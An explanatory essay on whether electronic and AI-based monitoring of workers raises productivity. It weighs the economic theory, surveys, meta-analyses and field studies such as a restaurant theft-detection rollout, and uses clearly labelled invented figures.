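# Does AI Worker Surveillance Raise Productivity?

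## What "raising productivity" means and how the claim can be tested

Worker surveillance is an employer's collection of information about its workers. Employers now often use a device or program to do this, and recording workers' behaviour or output in this way is called electronic monitoring. Psychologists call it electronic performance monitoring, and *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) uses a definition that goes back to the 1980s: the "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". Algorithmic management goes further by using software to assign, schedule, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of a manager.

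Employers usually defend both by saying they raise productivity. Whether this is true depends on what counts as productivity and on what the same workers would have produced without the software, neither of which is easy to determine.

### Four systems

In Amazon's French warehouses, each worker carries a scanner that records every scan. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the company €32 million over the system in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three of the indicators that Amazon calculated from those records. One flagged any scanner that lay idle for ten minutes or more, and another flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The third, which Amazon named "Stow Machine Gun", flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the one before. CNIL held all three unlawful, but PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine* reports that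 France's highest administrative court accepted them in December 2025. The court cut the fine to €15 million, mostly for keeping the data for 31 days. Amazon's reasoning for the third indicator was that hurried scans bring more mistakes, so the company itself accepts that faster work can be less accurate.

Call centres use AI performance scoring, in which a machine-learning model rates a worker's conduct or output. A supervisor can listen to only a handful of calls a week, but the software transcribes and marks every recorded call, for instance on whether the agent followed the script and sounded polite. Durbin (2026) reports in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that Burger King's owner was testing a similar system in 500 American restaurants in February 2026, using headsets that run on OpenAI's technology and track how friendly staff are to customers.

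Algorithmic scheduling changes the hours people work rather than how they behave at work. The software forecasts demand, typically from past sales, and sets shifts to match. If it forecasts a slow Tuesday afternoon in a shoe shop, it schedules two assistants where a manager might have scheduled three. Sales per hour worked can rise without anybody selling faster, because the shop has paid for fewer hours.

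A ride-hailing app such as Uber's combines most of these functions. It offers the driver a trip and a price, tracks the car by GPS, and collects a rating from the passenger. Many drivers never deal with a human manager.

Much of this does not require artificial intelligence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, notes that algorithmic management tools vary widely in sophistication. A scanner that flags ten idle minutes needs little more than a clock. Findings about older counting methods are therefore relevant to newer systems too, although a model that grades tone of voice can introduce new kinds of mistakes.

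### How common they are

The highest figures come from employers. In a survey published in 2025, the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

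Those numbers depend heavily on the definition, as the OECD says. A firm counts as an adopter if it has even one tool, such as a program that allocates shifts. Collecting data on workers also counts, even if no software processes it. The narrower categories are more informative. In the four European countries, 67% of firms had a tool for monitoring, but only 35% had one for evaluating performance. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor work.

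Workers report less, as expected, since a firm may use a tool on only some of its staff. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,273 American workers in July 2024 for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. In Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. 34% said that a computer system set their schedules at least some of the time, and 32% said the same of their tasks. These figures reflect workers' perceptions. Software can run without workers knowing about it, and some workers think they are tracked when they are not.

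The most relevant question for productivity is whether the employer tracks speed. In *Most Americans Feel Good About Their Job Security but Not Their Pay* (Lin, Horowitz and Fry, 2024), 43% of American employees surveyed in October 2024 said that their employer monitors how quickly they complete tasks. *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, reports a similar share, 38%, from a survey in 2022 and 2023. In that survey, 59% of people who find work through an app said that someone keeps track of their speed, compared with 27% of those in permanent, full-time day jobs.

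European workers report intrusive monitoring less often. *The Algorithmic Workplace* (Social Europe, 2025) summarises a survey of 70,316 workers in all EU countries. In the survey, 37% reported digital monitoring of their working hours and 12% reported monitoring of their calls or emails, while 24% said software automatically allocated their working time. Only 2% were subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management.

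### One packer, several kinds of productivity

Productivity is output of a given quality per unit of input, and labour productivity uses hours as the input. The output-per-hour figure that a scanner produces is incomplete because it doesn't account for quality.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A packer fills 100 parcels an hour before her warehouse installs scanners and 108 afterwards. The table converts every cost into parcels, so a cost of 2 means resources worth as much as two correctly packed parcels.

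| Per paid hour, in parcels (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels packed | 100 | 108 |
| Packed wrongly | −1 | −3 |
| **Correct parcels** | **99** | **105** |
| Putting the errors right | −1 | −3 |
| Injuries | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Turnover (hiring and training replacements) | −2 | −3.5 |
| The monitoring system | 0 | −1 |
| **Net output** | **95.5** | **96** |

Output per hour rose 8%. Quality-adjusted output, which counts only correct parcels, rose about 6%. Productivity net of costs, meaning what remains after paying for everything the faster pace used up, rose about 0.5%.

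The result depends heavily on the small rows. With one more parcel's worth of turnover, the scanners would have made the warehouse less productive, while the supervisor's screen would still have shown 108. If errors had stayed at one an hour, the net gain would have been nearly 5%. Getting from the 8% to the net figure requires measuring the other rows.

Errors tend to rise in such cases because of what economists call the multitasking problem, in which effort shifts towards what the employer measures or rewards and away from what it does not. A wrong parcel is returned, which reveals the error, but other work gives no such signal. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) describes a pharmacist at a medical clinic who reviewed the histories and blood work of patients with chronic illnesses and adjusted their drugs, often through an interpreter. Her employer tracked the length of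 her calls and appointments and asked why she took so long. Shorter appointments would have raised the number of patients she saw per hour, but whether they would have raised her output depends on how well she adjusted the drugs, which time records do not measure.

The table also does not show how the packer got to 108. The new screen may show her which box fits, so that she packs more with the same effort. Or she may walk faster and skip the water fountain, in which case her work intensity, or effort per hour, has risen. If she puts in 8% more effort to pack 8% more parcels, her output per unit of effort has not changed. Labour productivity statistics treat the two cases alike because they count hours, not effort, but only the second case requires her to work harder. Equitable Growth found that 46% of workers who reported productivity monitoring "all the time" said they worked faster than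 is healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those who reported none. About 9% of the constantly monitored had suffered a work injury in the past year, compared with about 4% of those who reported no monitoring. This comparison cannot prove that monitoring was the cause, but it is a reason to keep the injury row in the table.

Profit is a different quantity again, because it depends on what the firm pays as well as on what it produces. Suppose a correctly packed parcel is worth 30 cents to the warehouse, so the net gain of half a parcel an hour is worth 15 cents. If the firm also cuts the packer's wage by 50 cents an hour, profit rises by 65 cents an hour, and more than three-quarters of that comes out of her pay. This part is a rent shift, meaning a gain to the firm that is a loss to its workers, with no increase in what they produce together. Monitoring may make the wage cut possible. Some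 firms pay an efficiency wage, which is pay above the worker's next-best option, so that workers keep up their effort to avoid losing the job. A firm has less need to pay this wage if it can see every pause.

So an employer who reports that the scanners "paid for themselves" may be telling the truth and still have said nothing about productivity.

### The argument in four premises

Defenders of these systems seldom lay out their case in full. A fair reconstruction would be this:

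- Premise 1: Monitoring changes how people work.
- Premise 2: The change raises net output.
- Premise 3: Firms adopt monitoring because of that gain.
- Premise 4: Competition then makes other firms follow.

Widespread monitoring is evidence that monitoring raises productivity only if premises 3 and 4 hold. People often argue that the software must work because most large firms monitor their workers, and firms that wasted money on useless software would lose out to firms that did not. But if firms buy monitoring for some other reason, or if a mistake of this size does not put them at a competitive disadvantage, then the OECD's 90% is evidence only that firms buy the software.

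Premise 1 rests on the theory of moral hazard, which holds that a worker may supply less effort than agreed when the employer cannot observe it. Testing the premise requires comparing behaviour with and without monitoring. It is the easiest of the four premises to test because monitoring systems record behaviour, though someone must collect the same records for the unmonitored group.

Testing premise 2 requires more data than testing premise 1. It requires figures on output, errors, injuries, resignations and the cost of the system, all from the same workplaces and over a period long enough for harms that develop slowly to appear. Premise 1 can be true even when premise 2 is false. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* mentions a 2020 study of truck drivers in which those under electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving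 hours but more likely to crash. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that the tools had improved their own decisions. The OECD treats this as one channel to higher productivity, and it may be one, but managers' opinions are weak evidence for premise 2 because they don't measure output, such as the number of correct parcels.

Testing premise 3 requires evidence about firms' motives: internal documents, the terms on which firms buy the software, and whether adoption is most common where the gain would be largest. Employers' survey answers help only a little, because firms will say "productivity" whether they want output or obedience.

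Premise 4 is a claim about markets, so no experiment inside a single warehouse can establish it. Testing it requires finding out whether firms that adopt surveillance take business from their rivals, and whether those rivals then adopt it too or shrink. When the regulator CNIL set Amazon's fine, it took into account that the constraints on workers had given the company a competitive advantage in online retail. Premise 4 starts from such an advantage, but showing that it exists would require comparing Amazon's costs with those of a similar seller that didn't use the scanners.

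### Why a fair test is hard

Firms rarely introduce monitoring on its own. A warehouse that brings in scanners in March may, in the same month, set a work rate, which is the number of units it expects each worker to process per hour. If it punishes workers who fall short, the work rate becomes a quota. It may also introduce a weekly bonus and appoint a new site manager. If output has risen by June, any of these changes could be the cause. Such bundling is normal in the United States, where more than three-quarters of managers in the OECD survey said that their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools. Kalischko and Riedl reviewed more than three decades of research and found studies in which monitoring improved performance more when it came with feedback or consequences. A sceptic could say that the feedback caused the improvement in those cases, and that a manager might have given it without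 electronic monitoring.

Firms that adopt monitoring also differ from other firms before they adopt it. In the Equitable Growth survey, 88% of workers in organisations with at least 1,000 people reported some monitoring, compared with 43% in those with fewer than ten. Large firms also tend to have better machinery and more training, so they would probably have higher output per hour even without monitoring. Union members reported more monitoring than other workers, 85% compared with 64%. But when Mac and colleagues asked only about speed tracking in California, they found no difference by union membership. How adopters differ therefore depends on the tool, so researchers cannot correct for these differences with a standard list of adjustments.

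Causation can also run the other way, from productivity to surveillance. In a survey by ADP Research (2025), people who felt watched at work were little more than a third as likely as everyone else to rate their own productivity as high. This could be because surveillance wears people down, because managers watch people who are already struggling, or because unhappy workers both notice the cameras more and rate themselves lower.

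Random assignment deals with most of this. Suppose a company with 40 warehouses installs scanners in 20 of them, chosen at random. The two groups should then be alike on average in size, machinery and management, even in ways nobody recorded. If their net output later differs by more than chance would produce, the difference is the effect of whatever the company installed.

The lottery measures the combined effect of everything the company installed. If the 20 warehouses got scanners and a bonus, separating the two effects takes more groups, some with scanners only and some with the bonus only. AI feedback on calls also has two effects to separate. The deployment effect is what changes when AI actually produces the feedback, and the disclosure effect is what changes when the firm tells workers that it does. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the source of the feedback and the announcement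 separately, which means that some workers receive AI feedback believing that a person wrote it. A six-week trial could also find a gain that is gone within the year. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, told Scientific American that workers may briefly improve under monitoring and then drift back to their routines.

Most firms will not assign a monitoring system at random, so researchers usually use difference-in-differences instead. This method compares the change at sites that adopted a system with the change over the same period at sites that did not. Suppose a warehouse gets new scanners and its packing rate rises from 100 to 108 parcels an hour between January and June (these figures are also invented). At a sister warehouse without the scanners, the rate rises from 100 to 105 because both sites got better boxes that spring. The estimated effect of the scanners is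 8 minus 5, or 3 parcels an hour. The method removes the effects of any fixed difference between the two sites and of anything that affected both equally.

It also assumes that productivity at the two warehouses would have followed the same trend if neither had got scanners. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers look at whether the trends matched beforehand, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The assumption fails if, for example, head office sends the scanners to a site where productivity is temporarily low. Productivity there would probably have recovered anyway, and researchers would wrongly attribute the recovery to the scanners.

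Single studies of either kind cover one firm and one system, so reviewers try to combine them. Kalischko and Riedl used a crude method, counting the results of 20 studies of monitoring and performance. Nine found a positive effect, four found a negative effect and seven found none. Positive results outnumbered negative ones, but a count gives a study of 30 students the same weight as a study of 3,000 clerks and ignores the size of the effects.

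A meta-analysis averages the effects found in different studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If two small studies each find a gain of 10%, give or take 5 points, and a large one finds no gain, give or take 1 point, a simple count is two to one in favour. But the standard method weights each study by the inverse of its squared margin of error, so the large study counts 25 times as much as each small one, and the average gain is below 1%. This is one reason a count of studies can favour monitoring while the best-known pooled analysis, from 2022, found no correlation between monitoring and performance.

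Pooling studies cannot correct their flaws. If most of them combined monitoring with feedback, the average mixes the effects of the two. An average also doesn't show the effect in any particular workplace. An average of zero could come from twenty warehouses where the scanners had no effect, or from ten where productivity rose 8% and ten where it fell 8%.

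## Why being watched could help or hurt, and what pooled studies show

Economists have one main argument that a packer will pack more when a scanner tracks her work, while economists and psychologists together have at least four that she will pack less or pack worse. These arguments are more compatible than they seem, because each depends on conditions such as whether anybody acts on the records. Those conditions are often missing in psychology laboratories, where researchers ran most studies of monitoring and performance.

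### Why monitoring could raise output

The argument that surveillance raises productivity starts from moral hazard. Suppose a firm knows only how many parcels each packer in its warehouse finished by the end of the shift. A low count may mean that a packer slacked or that the conveyor stalled. The firm could pay her strictly by the parcel, but then her income would depend on the conveyor, and she would want higher pay to accept that risk. So the firm ties only a little of her pay to the count, which gives her little reason to hurry.

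In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström showed that a signal has value in a contract if it reveals something about effort that output doesn't already reveal, even if the signal is noisy. Economists call this the informativeness principle. A second copy of a packer's output count therefore has no value, but a log of conveyor stoppages does, even though it doesn't record the packer, because it helps the firm interpret a low count.

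A simple model of the kind that Holmström developed with Paul Milgrom shows how this works. The worker gets a fixed wage plus a share *b* of her measured output. Measured output is her effort plus random noise with variance *V*, and an effort of *e* costs her *ce*²/2. She adds effort until one more unit costs her as much as it earns her, which gives *e* = *b*/*c*. A larger share therefore produces more effort, but it also exposes her to more noise, for which the firm has to compensate her. If *a* measures how much she dislikes risk, the share that makes the two of them best off together is

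*b* = 1 / (1 + *acV*)

When *a*, *c* and *V* all equal 1, the best share is 0.5 and effort is 0.5. If a scanner cuts the noise to a quarter, the best share rises to 0.8 and effort rises too.

The scanner has no direct effect on effort in this model. Effort rises because the firm ties more pay to the better measurement, and fear of dismissal could have the same effect as a bonus. If the firm never looks at the scans, the model predicts no change. The predicted gain is therefore largest where the firm knew little about effort beforehand and now acts on what it learns. Holmström's principle does not establish how large the gain is, so a useful signal may still be worth less than the cost of the equipment that collects it.

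### Why monitoring could lower output

Holmström and Milgrom themselves raised the best-known objection, the multitasking problem, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In an invented example, a call-centre agent willingly gives her calls ten units of attention, five to speed and five to care, and a call is worth speed multiplied by care, or 25. Her employer then starts timing her and paying for short calls. She now gives twelve units, ten to speed and two to care, so a call is worth 20. She is working harder and her measured speed has doubled, but her employer gets a fifth less value from each call.

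The objection applies when the employer cannot measure an important part of the job and the measured part competes with it for the worker's attention. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract for such a job may be a flat wage, with no reward for the measured part. Employees describe such shifts of attention. *The case against performance metrics* (McNamara, 2026) reports a University of Queensland study of 283 employees in the United Kingdom in which intense monitoring was associated with neglect of whatever the employer did not track.

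The economist Bruno Frey raised another objection in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (1993). He argued that people who would have worked hard anyway see monitoring as a sign that their employer distrusts them, and that some respond by withdrawing effort they used to give freely, which economists call crowding out. Frey accepted that monitoring also disciplines people. He expected crowding out to outweigh this effect where employer and worker have a personal relationship, but not where they are strangers, so monitoring should be more likely to backfire in a small firm than on a platform whose drivers never meet a manager.

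Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a version of this idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired volunteers as "principals" and "agents". The principal first chose whether to set a minimum transfer. The agent, who started with 120 points, then decided how many to hand over, and each point handed over was worth two to the principal. A purely selfish agent would give exactly the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so setting a minimum should always earn the principal more.

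Imposing a minimum did not benefit the principal in this experiment. When the available minimum was 5 points, agents gave an average of 25.1 if the principal left them free and 12.2 if the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, they were 26.7 and 25.4, too close to tell apart. The minimum made selfish agents give more, but generous agents gave less, and only the highest minimum raised the selfish agents' giving enough to offset that. Agents also gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 than when the principal chose to, which suggests they were reacting to the principal's distrust.

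It is doubtful how far this result applies to surveillance. The principal learned how much the agent gave with or without a minimum, so the experiment tested a minimum-effort rule, which is closer to a warehouse quota than to a camera. The effect also shrank when Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner ran the experiment four more times with the two lower minimums. They reported in 2012 that agents still resented control, but usually not enough to cancel the gains from it.

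Stress could lower output more slowly. In 1979, the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed that strain builds up when a job combines heavy demands with little freedom over how to meet them. The demands first put a worker in a state of heightened energy, which may raise her performance for a while. If she can't use that energy as she sees fit, it turns into strain, and her work may eventually suffer. If Karasek is right, the same scanner could raise output in its first week and lower it in its second year, particularly in jobs that leave workers little control over their pace.

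Workers may also hide things from an observer, including better ways of doing the job. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein placed Chinese-born students as ordinary workers on the lines of a huge mobile phone factory in southern China. The other workers taught them quicker methods than the official ones, and to go back to the official method whenever a manager came near, because explaining an unapproved shortcut was more trouble than it was worth. Bernstein then had curtains put up around four of the factory's 32 lines making mobile data cards. Output of defect-free units on those lines rose by 10 to 15% and stayed higher over the following months.

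The factory kept counting each line's output, so the curtain hid only how people worked. Bernstein's result is therefore an argument against watching how people work, but not against measuring what they produce. Four lines are a small sample, and the curtain may have helped partly by reducing distractions. The curtain also hid workers from people, and nobody knows whether software that checks each movement against a standard procedure would have the same effect as human observers. If it did, the loss would be greatest where workers know more about the task than whoever wrote the procedure.

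Workers also hide idleness. Ravid, a management researcher whose meta-analysis appears below, told Scientific American that some people tap the keyboard now and then while they read a book at lunch. A firm that tracks keystrokes would record this as activity.

### What the pooled studies found

Two recent meta-analyses cover most of the research on whether these gains and losses occur. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, narrowed 9,617 search results to 63 studies, which contained 70 separate samples and 233 effect sizes. They registered their predictions in advance, including that monitoring would be associated with better performance.

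| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation (*r*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that monitored and unmonitored people do not differ on average. When the two groups are the same size and *r* is small, the gap between their averages is roughly 2*r* standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. The stress figure of 0.11 therefore means a gap of about 0.22 standard deviations. If you picked one monitored and one unmonitored person at random, the monitored one would be more stressed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. That is a small effect for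 any one person, though Siegel and colleagues point out that many people are monitored at work for hours a day over many years.

In the earlier warehouse example, packers average 100 parcels an hour. If their individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 parcels (an invented figure), a correlation of −0.01 is a loss of about a third of a parcel an hour. The interval runs from a loss of nearly two parcels to a gain of nearly one. The example's gain of eight parcels would need a correlation of about 0.26, far outside the interval. Even a gain at the top of the interval would not have covered the example's monitoring system, which cost the equivalent of one parcel an hour to run. An app that costs less might pay for itself with a gain of half a percent, but no study in this literature is precise enough to detect a gain that small.

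Counterproductive behaviour includes loafing, wasting the firm's resources and humiliating colleagues. Siegel and colleagues read the positive correlation as support for Frey, and suggest that workers who feel distrusted get even. That is possible, but all but one of the 11 samples came from outside the laboratory, and the measures were reports by workers or their coworkers. The correlation may instead arise because employers watch people more closely where there is already trouble.

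In the other meta-analysis, published online in 2022 and in the journal *Personnel Psychology* in 2023, Daniel Ravid and four colleagues pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people, including call-centre agents, office workers and police on patrol. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found more stress whatever form the monitoring took. They drew on many of the same studies as Siegel and colleagues, so the agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review of several lines of research, König (2024) also judges the overall effect on performance to be neutral, but König co-wrote the Siegel analysis, so this judgement is hardly independent.

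*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a 2020 draft of the analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues, covered 73 samples and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and task performance, meaning how well people do the core of their job. The interval, 0.03 to 0.19, excluded zero. When they added other kinds of performance, such as helping colleagues and learning, the correlation fell to 0.05 and the interval included zero. The published analysis, with 21 more samples, reports no evidence of a gain. Because the result depends on which studies the reviewers include and what they count as performance, the claim that monitoring has no effect on average deserves less confidence than its repetition in the press suggests.

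The draft also separated monitoring aimed at the task, such as typing speed, from monitoring aimed at the person, such as video or GPS. Warehouse scanners are closer to task monitoring. Even in this version of the analysis, which favoured monitoring, task monitoring had a correlation of only 0.01 with task performance across 16 samples. The correlation for person monitoring was 0.19 across 11 samples, although the two intervals overlap slightly.

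### Whether more intense monitoring makes things worse

Some journalists have gone further than "no effect" and reported that monitoring lowers performance. The Walrus' *Workplace surveillance is here, counting your mouse clicks and bathroom breaks* summarises Ravid's findings: "The more intense the monitoring, the more performance declines."

One result in the 2020 draft resembles this. Ravid and colleagues compared more invasive with less invasive monitoring, counting monitoring as more invasive if the employer tracked more things, tracked individuals more closely or gave workers less control over the tracking. More invasive monitoring was correlated with worse performance, at −0.22. But this average comes from six samples with 1,153 people, and its interval runs from −0.42 to −0.01, so it only just excludes zero. Four of the six samples measured contextual performance, which includes helping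 colleagues and other useful behaviour outside the core task. The average for those four is −0.19, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.13. There were too few samples to report an average for the core task.

Invasive monitoring is also different from intense monitoring. An employer who checks the same figure every day instead of every month monitors more intensely without tracking anything new. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) found that call quality was better where electronic assessments were more frequent, the opposite of the press claim. Scientific American reports that the published version of Ravid's analysis found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance. There is weak evidence that invasive monitoring makes people less helpful, but no good evidence for a general rule that performance falls as monitoring intensifies.

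### Why earlier reviews found a gain

Older syntheses were more favourable to monitoring. Carroll's meta-analysis (2006, published in a journal in 2008) found that more monitoring went with better performance. But she pooled studies in which monitoring was a means of giving workers feedback, so her average includes any effect of the feedback. Siegel and colleagues report that a 2019 conference paper by Nils Backhaus, a researcher at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, also found a positive effect, and they based their own prediction partly on it. *Context sensitive assistance and the effect of electronic monitoring at work* (Backhaus, 2018) is more cautious, describing the findings on performance as heterogeneous across 85 studies on monitoring and its effects.

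Feedback could therefore plausibly explain why some monitoring succeeds, and Siegel and colleagues tested this. Monitoring's correlation with performance was 0.05 when the system gave feedback and −0.02 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The links with higher stress and lower job satisfaction looked much stronger with feedback. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it, while the correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it.

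The extra stress in the samples with feedback could come from either the feedback or the setting. All 11 of the stress samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. The comparison is therefore also between students doing a temporary task and employees whose jobs depend on their measured performance. The performance samples have the same problem to a lesser degree, since 20 of the 21 without feedback came from laboratories, as did three of the six with feedback.

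### What the studies tested

In the Siegel analysis, 24 of the 32 performance samples came from laboratories. In one of the studies, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Five minutes is long enough to show whether a camera makes people nervous, but not what happens once they get used to it or strain builds up. König's review cites growing evidence that even body cameras do little to change police officers' conduct in the long run.

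The laboratory studies also tend to leave out the stakes on which the economists' prediction depends. In many of them, participants were paid the same whatever the monitor recorded. Siegel and colleagues could classify 28 performance samples by whether participants had a target to meet, and 24 had none. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, monitoring with nothing at stake should not change effort, so a null result under those conditions is consistent with moral hazard. The four samples with targets averaged −0.01, which doesn't support the economists' prediction, but four samples are too few to settle the question.

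Across eight workplace samples with 7,417 people, the correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.11. In the invented warehouse, that range runs from about one parcel an hour fewer to about three more. Three more would matter to a warehouse manager, so the pooled evidence doesn't show a gain in real workplaces, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories, so if workplace monitoring does bring a small gain, it probably comes with more stress than the overall average implies.

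Most of the workplace studies are not experiments. Siegel and colleagues found only three that varied monitoring experimentally in a field setting, including one on airline captains' fuel use. The rest mostly compare people who report more monitoring with people who report less, or monitored groups with unmonitored ones. In *Review zur Wirkung elektronischer Überwachung am Arbeitsplatz und Gestaltung kontextsensitiver Assistenzsysteme*, Backhaus warns that the jobs employers choose to monitor already differ from other jobs. Simple, repetitive work is easier to track, and it is often dull and stressful even without tracking. That could make monitoring look worse for workers than it is.

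The bias can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time. Monitoring was associated with better performance, whether it was meant to develop workers or prevent misconduct. Better management could explain both the monitoring and the performance. The study is newer than both meta-analyses, but adding one correlation from 223 people would barely change either average.

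The pooled studies offer an indirect check on the multitasking problem. If monitoring pushed people to trade quality for speed, it should raise the quantity of work and lower its quality. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and each. This is mildly reassuring about mistakes in tasks such as data entry, where an experimenter can easily count errors along with entries. But the theory predicts losses in whatever the monitor misses, and Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeffrey Stanton and Amanda Julian (2002) in which people concentrated on the monitored aspects of their work and disregarded the others.

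### Gains and losses that cancel

The average effect is near zero, but effects differ between settings. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effects on performance vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, after allowing for chance error in each study. If those effects follow a bell curve around −0.01, then 95% of them lie between about −0.21 and 0.19. In the invented warehouse, that means anything from six fewer parcels an hour to six more. A manager and a union official who disagree about whether monitoring worked may therefore both be right about their own warehouses. About one setting in seven would have a correlation above 0.10, which is worth at least three more parcels an hour.

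Gains and losses can cancel even within a single study. In a 1995 experiment, John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb gave people a data-entry task and monitored some of them by computer. Skilled participants entered more when monitored, and unskilled ones entered less. Psychologists had seen the same pattern with human audiences long before. They explain that an observer raises a person's arousal, which helps with familiar tasks and interferes with difficult ones. A firm that monitored both skilled and unskilled workers could therefore see no change in total output while its new recruits fell behind. Kalischko and Riedl similarly conclude that monitoring seems to raise motivation mainly in simple, repetitive work, although the findings are inconsistent and few studies cover more complex work.

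König suggests that monitoring may also help and hurt the same person's productivity at once, which statisticians call suppression. A packer may work faster because the scanner can get her dismissed, but lose as much through strain or resentment. Under the Aiello and Kolb pattern, where monitoring helps skilled workers and hurts beginners, a firm could monitor only the skilled ones. If monitoring instead both helps and hurts every packer, the firm would have to find a way to keep the discipline while reducing the resentment, for instance by explaining what the scanner is for.

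Explanations seem to matter in at least one setting. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) found no average effect of surveillance, but lower output where nobody explained why it was there or why it had ended. The pooled studies are inconsistent on this point. In Ravid's draft, the correlation with task performance was 0.08 for monitoring with a stated performance purpose and −0.05 for monitoring with no stated purpose. Siegel and colleagues found the reverse, with −0.04 for a stated performance purpose and 0.03 for no stated purpose. The intervals overlap in both analyses, so chance could account for either difference.

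The results probably also vary because firms attach different pay and discipline to monitoring, which is the explanation Holmström's argument suggests. A scanner could easily have different effects depending on whether its data is used to award bonuses, used to dismiss workers, or never checked. Siegel and colleagues could not group the studies this way because they found no research on which personnel measures firms introduce together with monitoring.

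## Field experiments on monitoring: when it works and by what route

Studies inside working firms show more of what employers do with monitoring data, and several have found gains of 5 to 14% in sales or profit. But output per hour worked rose by only perhaps 2% in the American restaurants described below, and it fell in Kenyan minibuses.

### Theft in American restaurants

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, report the best-known gain from monitoring. They followed 392 restaurants in five casual-dining chains as each installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searches till records for signs of theft and sends the manager a weekly report naming the servers involved. In one common trick, a server takes payment for a drink, then moves that drink on the computer to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same thing. The restaurant records one sale instead of two, and the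 server keeps the money from the other.

The vendor's installation team ordered its restaurant visits by its own travel schedule, not by sales or theft, so a difference-in-differences comparison is more believable here than in most studies of monitoring. The vendor also ran its software on records from before the installation, which let the researchers count earlier thefts that no manager had seen.

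| Per restaurant | Average in the sample | Change after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected theft, per week | $108 | −$24 (22%) |
| Revenue, per week | $43,697 | +$2,975 (about 7%) |
| Drink sales, per week | $8,879 | +$927 (about 10.5%) |
| Tips, as a share of card payments | 14.8% | +0.3 points |

The reduction in detected theft grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, while the revenue gain shrank somewhat. Taken together, the monthly estimates don't look like a brief reaction to something new. All these figures come from the 2013 working paper. The published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) covers the same 392 restaurants and also reports less theft and higher productivity.

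Hidden theft could explain part of why revenue rose by $2,975 when detected theft fell by only $24. The software flags only cases too blatant for a server to explain away, so servers were stealing much more than the $108 a week it flagged. When they stop, recorded revenue rises even if they sell no more meals. That part of the gain would be a transfer from dishonest servers to the restaurant, not an increase in productivity.

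Hidden theft probably can't explain the whole gain. If all theft fell by the same 22% as detected theft, servers would have to have been stealing about $13,500 a week, or 31% of revenue. That is hard to believe in an industry with profit margins of about 3.5%. But if the software deterred almost all theft, earlier theft of about 7% of revenue would be enough to explain the gain.

Tips are the best evidence that service also improved. Customers paying by card tipped a slightly larger share of the bill, which a fall in cash theft would not cause.

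Tips may also explain why servers improved. American restaurants pay most servers a fixed wage at or below the legal minimum, and tips make up the rest. A server who can no longer steal can make up the lost income by selling more drinks and desserts or by looking after customers better. This was the explanation in the 2013 paper. If it is right, the multitasking problem helped the firm, because servers moved their effort from stealing, which was now monitored, to selling, which earned them tips. In a restaurant with a flat wage, the same software might have stopped the theft without raising sales.

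Pierce and colleagues later lost confidence in that account. In the 2015 version, they weigh four explanations. According to Joe's *Week 11*, a summary written for a doctoral seminar, the results cast significant doubt on the idea that servers were making up for lost theft income. The explanation that fitted best, though the researchers could not test it directly, was that servers felt managers were now watching their work in general. If so, tips may matter less than the 2013 paper suggested. But tipping was the norm throughout the sample, so the study can't show what would happen without it.

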